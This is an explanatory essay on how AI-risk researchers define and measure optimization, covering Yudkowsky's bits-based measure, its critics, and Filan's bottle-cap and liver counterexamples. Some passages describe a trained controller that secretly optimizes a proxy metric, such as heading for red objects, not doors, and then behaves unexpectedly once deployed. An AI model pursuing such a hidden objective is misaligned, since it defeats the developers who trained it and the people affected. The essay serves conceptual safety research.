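# Defining Optimization and the Bottle-Cap Counterexample

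## What a definition of optimization has to do

In mathematics and engineering, optimization means selecting the best available option according to some criterion. People who study the risks of artificial intelligence use the word more broadly, describing evolution, companies, people and trained neural networks as optimizing for things. Many of their arguments depend on whether a given AI system optimizes in this sense, since a system that optimizes strongly for the wrong thing could do great harm. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure this kind of optimization in 2008, and several rival definitions have followed, but none is generally accepted. Evan Hubinger, who co-wrote one of the best-known definitions, called optimization "notoriously difficult to define" in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Dovetail's *Optimization*, a reference page from a group that studies the theory of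 agents, summarizes optimization as steering the future into a smaller region of what is possible, but acknowledges that researchers disagree about both the intuition and the formal definition.

### The mathematical case

The mathematical sense gives no such trouble. Davenport and Romberg (2026), in *Introduction to Convex Optimization*, build a problem from three parts: variables that someone controls, an objective function that gives every choice of the variables a score, and a constraint set that says which choices are allowed. If low scores are good, a solution is any allowed choice that scores no higher than every other allowed choice. For example:

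minimize (x² − 2)²
subject to x ≥ 0

Flint's *The ground of optimization* uses the objective function (x² − 2)² to show how a computer can find the square root of two by gradient descent, which means repeatedly stepping downhill. The function is never negative and equals zero only where x² is 2. The program starts from a guess of 1, where the slope is −4. A step of one thousandth of the slope moves the guess to 1.004, and further steps bring it as close to the square root of two, about 1.41421, as the machine's precision allows.

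An algorithm does not have to find the best option to count as an optimization algorithm. Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* that most problems are too hard for that. The local methods that train neural networks don't show how far their answer is from the best one. But somebody has to state the problem before any of these methods can start. Boyd and Vandenberghe describe this approach as "say what you want, not how to get it".

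### When nobody has stated the problem

An engineer might choose a candidate objective for a nail factory, such as the number of nails it makes for a given cost of inputs, and then change the factory to increase that number, as one would adjust a variable x to maximize a function. A tree ends up in a fairly predictable condition, tall and leafy, but no one wrote down an objective for it or listed its options.

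It is hardly easier to identify what people and animals optimize. Boyd and Vandenberghe mention models in which a person maximizes expected utility, an organism its reproductive success, and a cell its growth. They call these models very crude but say they often work very well. However, a model can predict behaviour well even if the organism has no such objective inside it. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, describe neurobiologists who set an animal a task and then work out the brain's algorithm by presuming that the brain performs the task optimally. The animal's own goal may be something else, and Wolpert and Korbel write that the vast majority of systems that nobody designed have no available objective function to rely on.

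The objective that developers write down for a trained network belongs to the training process, which searches for good values of the network's internal parameters. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) therefore separates what training has optimized a system to do from what the system itself optimizes for, if anything. If a network does run its own optimization, its objective needs to agree with the training objective only on the training data, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that errors of approximation, estimation and optimization also guarantee that the result of training departs somewhat from what the training objective specifies.

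The set of options is just as unsettled. A commenter on an essay about optimizers by the alignment researcher Daniel Filan considers the bubbles in a pot of boiling water, which reliably move to where the pressure is lower. Under the commenter's proposal, whether the bubbles are optimizing depends on whether one grants that a bubble had the "option" of going another way.

If any objective is allowed, every system counts as an optimizer. Even a brick perfectly optimizes an objective that scores whatever the brick does as 1 and everything else as 0. Altair, in *Draft: Detecting optimization*, answers with an analogy from coin tossing. A fair coin has about a one in a million chance of landing heads twenty times in a row, and the same chance of producing any particular jumbled sequence of twenty tosses, but only the run of heads makes people suspect the coin. If they had thought beforehand that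 one coin in ten thousand always lands heads, then after twenty heads that explanation would be about a hundred times as probable as a fair coin. A coin rigged to produce one particular jumble would explain that jumble equally well, but there are about a million possible jumbles, so the prior probability of a coin rigged for any one of them is tiny. Altair concludes that an objective deserves credence when the outcome it favours has a short description, and proposes measuring this by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This excludes the brick in principle, but no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so anyone who applies the test has to rely on estimates or on a sense of which outcomes look special.

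### Four terms

Definitions of optimization that can't rely on a stated problem use other concepts instead, which three tossed coins can illustrate. The *state space*, which Flint calls the configuration space, is the set of all configurations a system could be in. For the coins, it is the eight possible sequences of heads and tails. A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes from worse to better but doesn't measure the differences between them. If more heads is better, the eight sequences fall into four ranks. Altair stresses in *Draft: Introduction to optimization* that the ranking can be applied to a system with no mind, although the word "preference" suggests someone who has one.

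A *utility function* contains more than a ranking, because the sizes of the differences between its scores matter. Scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3 for the four ranks make each extra head worth the same, while scores of 0, 1, 2 and 100 keep the same order but put nearly all the value on the last head. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so scores of 10, 12, 14 and 16 express the same utility function as 0, 1, 2 and 3, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit express the same temperatures.

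The *baseline*, or default distribution, gives the probabilities of the outcomes if no optimization took place. Three heads from three coins is mildly surprising if the coins are fair, since the probability is one in eight, but ordinary if each coin lands heads nine times in ten, since the probability is then about 73 per cent. Altair imagines a rocket that carries samples home from a distant planet. An observer who treats every position between that planet and Earth as equally likely will find the rocket's arrival far more remarkable than one who treats only the paths its fuel allows as equally likely. Altair sees no single correct choice of baseline.

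### What the definition is for

Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* gives the clearest practical motive for defining optimization. A developer uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that it earns more reward, to select a controller for a machine. Unknown to the developer, the controller picks its actions by itself optimizing a metric that has so far stayed close to the reward. Once the developer deploys it, the controller could steer the world toward an outcome nobody intended.

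Hubinger and colleagues give a small example of two objectives that lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. All the doors in a set of training mazes happen to be red, so an agent earns the same reward by heading for doors as by heading for red things, and nobody could tell from its training record which it would pursue in a different maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, it may go skilfully to the red objects.

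Filan would like to identify such a controller by looking at the algorithm, ideally at its source code, since much of the point of a definition is to avoid running dangerous systems to find out whether they are optimizers. This requirement rules out defining an optimizer as a system whose behaviour nobody can usefully predict from its mechanics, but which becomes predictable on the assumption that it nearly optimizes some objective. Filan objects that anyone with the source code can compute the behaviour mechanically, so the definition would stop applying to a program that has not changed. In a later review of the essay, Filan reported knowing of no definition that met the need.

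A correct definition might still be of little use to an engineer. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* distinguishes a definition, which determines whether a system is optimizing, from an effective method for finding out, which may need approximations or extra assumptions about the system. For example, a definition that refers to every environment a machine could meet may be correct but impossible to check. Arguments about risk also need a definition, because a system's training does not settle what it optimizes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that training a system with reward does not establish that it maximizes reward in use. Anyone who reasons from a system's incentives therefore has to identify the criterion by which it decides and explain why that criterion is relevant to that system.

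### Four kinds of evidence

A test for optimization can use the outcome a system reached, its response to disturbance, the computation it runs, or how it is best described. Flint's square-root program scores well on all four. A program that just prints a stored number matches it only on the outcome.

| Evidence | Gradient-descent program | Program that prints a stored number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1.41421 | 1.41421 |
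| Disturbance: someone overwrites the number midway | Still arrives at 1.41421 | Prints the wrong number |
| Computation | Works out the slope of an objective function and steps downhill | Looks up a value |
| Best description | "Finds the square root of two" | "Prints 1.41421" |

The main definitions of optimization rely on different criteria. Yudkowsky's measure is based on the outcome and how improbable it was. Flint's definition depends on whether a whole system still converges after a disturbance. Hubinger and colleagues require the computation to include an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Abram Demski's distinction between selection and control also concerns how a system arrives at its result. Other accounts depend on whether an observer predicts the system better by supposing that it has a goal.

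With a real model, the kinds of evidence can support different conclusions. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had GPT-OSS-20B, a small open language model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on grids with walls. On 7-by-7 grids, 97 per cent of its moves were optimal, compared with 79 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping start and goal, made no significant difference. But the model picked up a useless key in 17 per cent of runs, perhaps because keys usually mean progress in games.

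The researchers then trained a second, small network to reconstruct a map of the grid from the model's internal activity. The map was blurry, but on average about 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been correct if the grid had matched the reconstructed map. This suggests that many of the errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a weak tendency to pursue the goal, which outcomes alone would not have shown. The evidence is partial, because editing the internal activity at single layers did not change what the model did, so the model may not use the map to choose its moves. The map also doesn't show whether the model scores its options against an objective, which one would need to know to apply Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

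### Counterexamples and the replies to them

Most arguments over these definitions rely on single cases in which a definition contradicts what nearly everyone firmly believes about a system. A false positive is a system that the definition wrongly counts as an optimizer, such as a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle but does not seem to optimize for anything. A false negative is an optimizer that the definition wrongly excludes. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan looks for false negatives of the test that calls a system an optimizer if its objective would score much lower without it. Filan adapts a kind of thought experiment from moral philosophy in which a person seems responsible for an act that would have happened anyway. If a real optimizer has a standby that would do the same job in its absence, the objective scores just as well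 without the original, so the original fails the test.

When screening AI systems before anyone runs them, a false negative is worse than a false positive, because it lets a dangerous system through instead of just wasting an inspector's time. The bottle cap counterexample still matters, because a test that counts a bottle cap as an optimizer may count nearly everything as one, which would make it useless for screening.

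There are four ways to respond to a counterexample: narrow the definition, accept the odd verdict, split the concept, or reject the question. Another commenter on Filan's essay would narrow the definition by requiring an optimizer to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of acting on it, and connect the sensing to the acting so that some objective tends to increase. This excludes a bottle cap, which senses nothing and can do only one thing. But each added condition may also exclude a system that should count as an optimizer. Demski raises a similar objection in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*: if systems that meet only a weaker definition are just as much of a problem, the stronger definition draws attention away from them. For this reason, Demski would not require a trained model to search explicitly before calling it an optimizer.

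One can also accept that odd cases count as optimization, though this makes the category so wide that belonging to it is no cause for alarm. Most definitions count a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley as optimization, and Dovetail is willing to "bite this bullet". When a reader suggested that a solar flare would qualify under the framework in *Introduction to optimization*, Altair agreed that it probably would.

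Altair and Dovetail both make up for some of that loss by splitting the concept. Optimization becomes the broad class, which includes balls and flares, and agents become the narrower class that contains the dangerous AI systems. Dovetail also distinguishes an optimizing system from an optimizer, and uses "optimizer" only when the optimization can be traced to a particular region of the system.

The remaining response is to reject the question. Flint does this when someone asks whether a single organ of a working person is the optimizer, which is like asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. A commenter on Filan's essay goes further, claiming that optimizers exist only in the minds of people who anthropomorphize things they do not understand, just as boiling bubbles look alive until one knows the physics. A reply in the same discussion offers the UCB algorithm, a standard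 method for choosing among options with uncertain payoffs, as a counterexample. The person replying can understand a machine running UCB down to the physical level and build another at will, yet it still looks like optimization to them. Even someone who agrees with the commenter needs some test for deciding which trained controllers are safe to switch on.

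## Measuring optimization by how small a target was hit

Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, wanted a single concept that would cover both human planners and natural selection. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), he recalls reaching it by generalizing from human intelligence, natural selection and an imaginary device from a story, all of which push the future into a narrow region of what is possible. His measure of optimization quantifies how narrow that region is. He introduced it in September 2008 in the essay *Optimization* and developed it a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*.

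The earlier essay uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. The car contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms, and almost every way of arranging them produces something that isn't a vehicle. Even shuffling only the parts of the air conditioner would nearly always break it. A few arrangements would be faster or safer, so the Corolla is not optimal. It is still highly optimized, because its designers had to hit a tiny target just to make a car that runs.

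### The calculation

The calculation needs a preference ordering and a measure, which gives every set of outcomes a size. If there are finitely many outcomes, the size of a set can simply be the number of outcomes in it. The steps are:

1. Find every outcome that ranks at least as high as the one that happened, including that one.
2. Add up their sizes.
3. Divide by the size of the whole space. This gives the probability that a random draw would have done at least as well.
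4. Take the reciprocal of that probability, and then its base-two logarithm. The answer is the optimization power in bits.

In one line:

optimization power = log₂ (1 / probability of doing at least as well at random)

Suppose a system has eight equally likely outcomes and ends up in the second-best. Two of the eight, or one in four, are at least that good, so the system scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits, the fourth-best 1 and the worst 0. A result so good that only one random try in a million would match it scores log₂ 1,000,000, or about 19.9 bits.

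Each additional bit means the target is half the size. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the raw improbabilities are enormous. Someone shuffling the letters of a book at random would need far more than a trillion attempts to get a play as good as Shakespeare's. A low score is little evidence of optimization, since a system that picked blindly among the eight outcomes would still average about 1.1 bits by sometimes landing near the top through luck.

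The formula uses only the order of the outcomes, not how much better one is than another. Systems with different preferences can be compared by how rare results as good as their own are, but not by the average utility they achieve. Yudkowsky explains in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008) that the zero point and unit of a utility function are arbitrary, so average utility provides no common scale.

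The ordering has to be consistent. In evolution, gene variant A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A. Yudkowsky does not count a population's cycling through these variants as optimization. He also does not expect anyone to calculate exact scores for most real problems. The exact score is an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

### Adding bits, and the link to entropy

Bits add up across independent systems. If a machine hits a target covering a quarter of the possibilities in one system and a target covering an eighth in another, a random draw would hit both targets one time in 32. The combined result is 5 bits, with 2 from the first system and 3 from the second.

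The sum is exact only if the joint target contains just those outcomes that are at least as good as the actual result in both systems. If a gain in one system can make up for a loss in the other, the target is larger. For example, if the outcomes in two copies of the eight-outcome system are scored from 0 to 7 and pairs are ranked by their total, coming second-best in both gives a total of 12. Six of the 64 pairs score at least that high, so the result counts as about 3.4 bits rather than the 4 given by adding the two systems' bits.

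Yudkowsky also connects the measure with entropy, which is roughly the number of bits it would take to specify a system's exact state. The second law of thermodynamics says that total entropy cannot fall. *Measuring Optimization Power* illustrates the connection with a switch that determines whether the world is saved or destroyed. Nobody knows whether the switch is set to 0 or 1, and someone forces it to 1. This removes one bit of entropy from the switch, so one bit has to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat sent into space. Physical entropy has not fallen, but people care about the switch and not the photon, so relative to their preferences the world's entropy is one bit lower.

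Yudkowsky thinks life pretty much consists of moving disorder out of the things one cares about and into things one doesn't. If people's preferences did not divide the world this way, the second law of thermodynamics would rule out optimization. A commenter asked whether another mind might care only about the photon and see a photon-maximizer that hit the switch by accident. The formula allows that reading, since an event has no score until someone supplies a preference ordering.

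### When to call something an optimizer

Even a brick scores highly under an ordering that ranks whatever the brick does first, so a high score alone does not make something an optimizer. Yudkowsky therefore requires that assuming a goal make the description of events shorter. Stating what a mind wants and how powerful it is takes some number of bits, and the statement must save more bits than that in describing what happens. For a jumbled sequence of coin tosses it saves nothing, because specifying the sequence a mind supposedly wanted takes as many bits as listing the tosses.

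Robin Hanson, an economist who often debated Yudkowsky, raised the same problem in a comment on *Optimization*, but added that it seems to cause surprisingly little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things people call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than anyone observes them, and that members of the same class, such as humans, often want similar things. An observer can use some of the evidence to infer a goal, some to infer how powerfully the system pursues it, and the rest to check the resulting predictions.

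Yudkowsky requires that talk of optimization shorten the description of a system, and also that there be no better description without it. "The coin wants to land heads" summarizes a long run of heads very well, but "the coin always lands heads" does so equally well without mentioning wants. Goals are useful for prediction when people can disturb a system enough to lose track of its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final result. For example, someone playing the chess computer Deep Blue can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. By contrast, predicting where billiard balls will stop after a shot normally requires working through all the collisions.

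Both conditions depend on what the observer knows. Yudkowsky accepts that a powerful enough mind might predict a human being without mentioning goals, by modelling the brain as if it were a machine with moving parts. The proposal is therefore open to Filan's complaint that a program should not stop being an optimizer when someone reads its source code. The same question arises for later theories based on description length.

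A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* tested the proposal on the principle of least action, a law of physics under which moving bodies follow the path that, in simple cases, minimizes a quantity called the action. The actual path always beat the best one the commenter could think of, much as the chess champion Garry Kasparov's moves did, so the commenter asked whether the principle was infinitely intelligent. The formula does give an infinite score if the actual path is the single best of a continuous range of paths, because a random draw has no chance of matching it. Newton's laws predict the same path without any goal, and the least-action description is about as compact as they are. Whether this counts as optimization therefore depends on which description is preferred when the two are equally compact. The example of the coin that always lands heads suggests preferring the mechanical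 description, which here is Newton's laws.

Another commenter found a statistical mistake in Yudkowsky's claim that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes. Yudkowsky's reason was that the score expresses how surprising the event would be without such a process. But the score, like a p-value, is based on the probability of doing *at least* this well by chance. Strength of evidence depends on the probability of the actual result if there is an optimizer, divided by its probability if there is none.

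Chance would match or beat a 10-bit result only once in 1,024 tries, but the result is still evidence against an optimizer if we know that any optimizer in the area would achieve at least 100 bits. The commenter is right about this, but Yudkowsky's condition about description length avoids the mistake, because the message has to include how powerful the supposed mind is, and a 100-bit mind would be very unlikely to produce a 10-bit result.

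### Easy problems with high scores

Readers objected most strongly that trivial tasks can earn enormous scores. A commenter whom Yudkowsky addressed as Toby compared two programs that each print ten million bits. One has to make all the bits identical, and the other has to print a nice-sounding song in MP3 format. Only two strings have identical bits, so printing either one scores 9,999,999 bits of optimization. Far more strings are nice songs, so a song scores lower, even though composing one is much harder than writing the few lines of code needed to print ten million ones.

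Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy because a human mind thinks of the short program that solves it without noticing any effort. A solver that submitted random strings to a black box that only accepts or rejects them would take longer to find a string of identical bits than to find a song. Yudkowsky concluded that "impressiveness" is more complicated than optimization and has to be built on top of it.

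A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* later pointed out that if the black box reported how close each attempt came, a solver could correct the string one bit at a time and finish in roughly ten million tries, while the song would still be hard. Yudkowsky's defence therefore works for blind search, which hardly any useful solver relies on.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, stated the objection in general terms under *Optimization*. A tiny target in a gigantic space is trivial to find if the space slopes smoothly towards it, while a larger target in a smaller space can be practically impossible to find if the space has little structure or its structure is misleading. Phil Goetz added the example of finding the point nearest to the origin. Enlarging the space by any amount raises the score but doesn't make the problem harder.

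In reply, Yudkowsky separated how difficult a problem feels, how much optimization power goes into solving it, and how much intelligence the solver uses. Deep Blue's programmers worked hard once and could then win as many games as they liked by pressing a button, whereas Kasparov had to exert power in every game. He would compare Kasparov with Deep Blue, and the programmers with natural selection. Deep Blue would play just as powerfully if its program had been easy to write. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky called a program that plays perfect checkers the most powerful possible optimizer for that game, though perhaps not the most efficient.

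Legg was not persuaded, because Yudkowsky had presented the bits as a way to quantify the power of a *mind*, and a very simple algorithm on modest hardware could score very highly on a problem like Goetz's without being a powerful mind in any reasonable sense. Legg seems to be right about this. A score on one problem measures how rare the result was, but it is little evidence of what else the system could do. Yudkowsky came close to conceding this when he told Toby that people legitimately prefer to talk about optimization across several problems. With only one problem, the message "this is the goal" may be no shorter than "this is the output".

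### Armstrong's critique

The mathematician Stuart Armstrong sought a rigorous version of the measure in *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) and found two faults in Yudkowsky's. One is that nobody had explained what "a million random tries" means. The formula leaves the choice of baseline open, and that choice can greatly change the score. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* had given the example of searching for the shortest program that prints the human genome. Allowing programs of up to ten gigabytes instead of one probably doesn't change the difficulty of the search, but if every program counts equally, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score for the same answer.

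Armstrong's other complaint is that the bits measure how hard a solution would be to find but not how good it is. Armstrong sees nothing to fear in an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters replied that this mismatch between bits and value is a fact about the problem. Suppose solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is then enough to secure 0.99, and another hundred bits can add no more than 0.01. That is true, but estimating how much an AI could change still requires looking at the values, and later versions of the measure reintroduce utilities for that purpose.

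A commenter on Armstrong's essay illustrated Legg's objection with two problems. In the first, a program receives two numbers, x and z, and has to find the y that makes x + y equal z, which is subtraction. In the second, it receives a logical formula and has to find true-or-false values for the variables that make the formula true. This second problem is called SAT, and computer scientists knew of no efficient general method for solving it. Both problems can be set up so that a random guess has the same chance of success. A program that subtracts then scores as many bits as a machine that solves SAT efficiently, though the SAT solver would be far more powerful in any ordinary sense.

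Armstrong did defend the measure against the common objection that it ignores resources. Tim Tyler had argued in 2008 that if time and the number of trials don't count, the "best" algorithm is usually exhaustive search, which tries every option. When the objection came up again, Armstrong answered that resources already affect the score through the outcome. If an AI will be smashed in a year unless it produces something, and it spends the year on an exhaustive search, it will achieve nothing and score zero. This works if the score belongs to a particular system, including its hardware and power supply, but an algorithm considered apart from any machine has no definite score.

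### Power without intelligence

An AI can also do a great deal and score almost nothing. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is to keep a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures the energy of a whole star, to support an endless investigation into whether the coin is really gone. It scores slightly less than 1 bit, because the coin had about an even chance of not landing heads anyway.

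This case challenges Yudkowsky's argument in *Optimization* that an AI with only a weak ability to steer the future towards its preferences could not do much harm or much good. The coin-guarding AI is weak by the formula but would still be a catastrophe for anyone living near that star. One could instead score the sphere as a device for collecting energy, much as Yudkowsky scores a car that people want only for getting around. The sphere would then score many bits, but the scorer would have to know in advance to measure energy collection.

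The same commenter imagined a village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account. The idiot can now achieve far more than Einstein, using plans that begin with logging in and would never occur to Einstein, but nobody would call the idiot more intelligent. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, Patel (2026) describes a conversation that raised a similar problem. After Patel defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, the other person asked whether Donald Trump was then the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin.

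Yudkowsky can accept that the idiot outscores Einstein, because the score is not meant to measure intelligence. When a reader objected that amputating a man's limbs would make him less intelligent under the definition, Yudkowsky answered that it would make him less powerful, and that a man who could still shape the world to his wishes without limbs would have to be very intelligent.

It is less clear whether the score measures a lasting ability or a single achievement. Another commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* considered a puzzle with eight configurations: one solved, one nearly solved, and six equally bad. A machine that always solves it scores 3 bits. If the machine solves the puzzle twice, it scores 6 bits, because only one of the 64 possible pairs of results is as good. It seems odd for a machine to gain power by repeating the same job.

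The commenter suggested calling the bits from an actual run "optimization pressure" and the expected number of bits per run "optimization power". A less reliable machine might nearly solve the puzzle twice and then solve it once, exerting 7 bits of pressure in total, or about 2.3 per run. If in the long run it solves the puzzle 9,999 times in 10,000, its power is almost 3 bits and those three runs were bad luck. With this repair, one outcome is no longer enough to determine a system's power, because one also needs to know what the system would probably do on other occasions.

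### Improbability and effort

Many of these disputes come from treating the improbability of a result as if it were the effort behind it. A commenter on the same essay compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a landscape of many hills. If the two landscapes are the same size and each has one highest point, reaching it earns the same score in both. But a climber that always walks uphill will succeed on the single hill and may get stuck on a minor peak in the other landscape. Yudkowsky replied that the commenter was asking about effort, which depends on the search method as well as the space. Natural selection would climb a smooth slope in small steps, while a human could use calculus to jump most of the way. He takes random selection as the base case because without it no space is easy to search in an absolute sense.

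Yudkowsky suggests measuring intelligence by dividing optimization power by the resources used. Evolution produced the butterfly, which human engineers could not build when he was writing, but evolution needed whole ecosystems and billions of years to do it. He thinks engineers with that much time and that many experiments would do overwhelmingly better, so he calls evolution stupid by human standards.

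Hanson objected that dividing by resources makes little sense, and proposed a production function, which economists use to describe how output depends on each input. Yudkowsky admitted in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that the division was "handwaving". If one mind gets 40 bits from a trillion computing operations and another gets 80 bits from two trillion, the ratios are equal, but the second mind is probably better designed. Yudkowsky would settle for a partial ordering, which ranks one mind above another if it does better with the same resources, but leaves many pairs unranked.

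Measuring bits per second does not solve the problem either. In a comment on a 2012 rerun of *Measuring Optimization Power*, Richard Kennaway pointed out that this makes the score proportional to clock speed. A desk calculator running a billion times faster would score a billion times higher, although it could still only do arithmetic.

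## The bottle cap and the liver

Unlike a desk calculator, a bottle cap computes nothing, yet it does very well on any test that compares the world with a system in it to the world without that system. Filan made this the standard counterexample in a 2018 essay and credited Demski, who had thought of the cap when the two discussed the idea. According to a later comment under the essay, Demski deserves between half and all of the credit for the example.

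The essay challenges the counterfactual-difference test, which says that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective scores much higher than it would if the system didn't exist or did something random instead. To apply the test, someone must choose an objective, draw a boundary around the system, and estimate what would happen if everything inside the boundary vanished or were scrambled, but they don't need to know how the system works.

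Filan considers a lid screwed onto a bottle of water. Without the lid, the water would probably evaporate, or spill when someone knocked the bottle over. A loose lid, or one with a hole in it, would also let water escape. The proper lid keeps the water in much more reliably, so it passes the test as an optimizer of the water staying in the bottle. Filan thinks this verdict is wrong because the lid is just a rigid object, and the optimizer is whoever designed it to keep the water in.

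A bottle cap can score high on Yudkowsky's measure. Suppose, for illustration, that an uncapped bottle left in the back of a car for a month still holds its water one time in 1,024, while a capped bottle always does. If the uncapped bottle is the baseline, and water inside ranks above water outside, the probability of doing at least as well without the cap is 1 in 1,024. The cap therefore scores log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits, while the machine that always solves the puzzle with eight configurations scores only 3. A loose cap that held the water half the time would score 10 bits when it worked and 0 when it didn't, for an average of 5 bits, which is still more than the machine scores. Roofs, dams and paperweights would score bits in the same way.

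### Oesterheld's version of the test

Filan attributes this type of definition to Yudkowsky and Caspar Oesterheld. Oesterheld's definition, in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015), includes the counterfactual comparison, but it also has other parts and a different purpose. Preference utilitarianism is the ethical view that the best outcome is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. Stating this view exactly for a physical world requires working out which objects have preferences and what those preferences are. Oesterheld uses cellular automata, simulated worlds made of cells that change state according to a fixed rule, in which nothing is labelled as a person.

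Oesterheld starts from how someone might study a very odd organism. They could put it into different environments and see which quantities it increases. But some quantities increase anyway. Entropy rises with or without the organism, so people wouldn't normally say that the organism prefers more entropy. Oesterheld then uses Bayes' theorem to turn the comparison into a probability for each possible goal:

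P(goal | object) = P(object | goal) × P(goal) / P(object)

P(object | goal) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick this object. It is lower if many other objects would serve the goal equally well. P(goal) is the prior probability of the goal, which is higher for goals that take fewer symbols to describe. P(object) is the sum of the numerator over all possible goals, which makes the final probabilities sum to one.

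The numbers for the bottle cap are also invented. Someone who wants to keep water in a bottle might choose a cork or a different cap, so suppose they would pick this exact cap one time in 1,000. Suppose someone who doesn't care what they get picks at random from a million objects. Suppose also that the water goal has a prior probability of 1 per cent and that not caring has nearly all the rest. Multiplying each prior by the chance of picking this cap gives 10 in a million for the water goal (0.001 × 0.01) and about 1 in a million for not caring (0.000001 × 0.99), so the probability of the water goal rises to about 91 per cent. Someone who wanted an object of exactly this shape would be certain to choose the cap, but describing the shape takes so many symbols that the prior for this goal might be one in a billion, so including it hardly changes the result.

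The formula treats "the cap's goal is to keep the water in" and "whoever chose the cap wanted to keep the water in" as the same hypothesis. Oesterheld does this deliberately, arguing that a purely physical world contains only the object and no true intention behind it. The cap therefore gets its chooser's goal, but Filan's objection depends on distinguishing the cap from its designer.

The chooser in the formula is hypothetical, so the formula does not automatically assign a trained controller its developer's goal. If an agent heads for red things even when the doors are blue, someone who wanted red things would be more likely to choose it than someone who wanted doors. The formula can therefore detect the kind of mismatch that worries Filan, but it cannot distinguish a tool that suits a goal from a system that pursues one. Oesterheld lists a similar worry among the open problems: when the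 formula is used for ethics, trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the moral comparison of different histories. This is hard to check because the formula is uncomputable.

### Why the cap is not enough

Filan admits that the bottle cap isn't a very compelling counterexample to Yudkowsky, who counts a system as an optimizer only if no description of it is simpler than one that mentions goals. "A rigid object of a certain shape" describes a bottle cap more simply than any account of what it optimizes. So the bottle cap is not an optimizer under Yudkowsky's full definition, even if it scores 10 bits.

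This escape makes Filan uncomfortable, because some systems fall short of the optimum in complicated ways that are easy to predict from their source code, and those should surely still count as optimizers. For example, a route planner might search for the quickest way across a city but, because of a bug, treat every bridge as closed during odd-numbered hours. Assuming that it finds the quickest route will often lead to wrong predictions, even though anyone with the code can predict its behavior exactly. If the code is also the shortest accurate description, the planner does not count as an optimizer, although all it does is compare routes and choose the quickest it can find.

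A defender of Yudkowsky could answer that "finds the quickest route but treats bridges as closed in odd-numbered hours" is a short description too. The verdict then depends on a small difference in length between two descriptions, and a few more bugs could reverse it. Those extra bugs would be a strange reason to stop worrying about a controller, since a badly programmed optimizer can still do harm.

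### The liver and the bank balance

Filan therefore offers another case, a liver, which has no short mechanical description. If Filan's liver were missing or behaved very differently, Filan would die and stop earning money, leaving a much lower bank balance. The liver also seems close to the best possible for increasing that balance, because Filan finds it hard to imagine anything a liver could do to make it much higher while the rest of the body works as it does. Yudkowsky's formula would give the liver a huge score, because almost no arrangement of a liver's cells would keep its owner alive and earning.

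It still seems wrong to say that the liver is optimizing a bank balance. Filan would rather say that it removes toxins, makes proteins and produces chemicals needed for digestion, even though this describes the liver less precisely. A commenter didn't see why it was less precise. One possible reason is that a list of functions doesn't specify how much of each protein the liver makes or when, while "whatever keeps the balance highest, given the rest of the body" leaves very little unspecified. If so, the description that seems wrong predicts more than the one Filan prefers, which is awkward for any definition that relies on prediction.

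The bank balance depends on the liver for two reasons, neither of which requires the liver to maximize money. First, the liver is a product of evolution, which Filan calls a sort of optimization process for agents that reproduce a lot, and the traits evolution favoured have a lot to do with being able to earn a living. Second, the liver "sort of" optimizes parts of digestion, which its owner needs in order to earn anything.

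Given Filan's concession about digestion, the case shows that the test can assign the wrong objective to a system that may well be optimizing something else, not that a liver optimizes nothing. The same test would also count a liver as optimizing the number of birthday cards its owner sends and the number of hills its owner climbs. A developer who fears that a controller is optimizing an unexpected metric needs to know which metric it is, and a test that lists everything the controller makes possible won't help much.

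Yudkowsky's condition about descriptions may work better here than Filan allows. "Keeps its owner alive" predicts the liver's behaviour about as well as "keeps its owner's balance high", and it is shorter because it doesn't mention banks or jobs. The condition would then rule out the bank balance as the liver's goal but still count the liver as an optimizer of its owner's survival, a claim that is much harder to dismiss. Oesterheld's formula gives a similar result. Given the rest of the body as it is, a chooser who wanted a high balance would pick a working liver, and so would one who wanted the owner to be healthy. Only the prior probabilities can separate the two goals, and those depend on which goal is simpler to describe.

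### Attempts to repair the test

One commenter was surprised that nobody had mentioned that real optimizers with relevant goals produced both the cap and the liver. The commenter suggested keeping the test but weakening its conclusion, so that if an objective would score much lower without a system, we conclude only that the system is *downstream* from an optimizer of that objective. The test then correctly classifies the cap as downstream from a designer who wanted to keep water in bottles.

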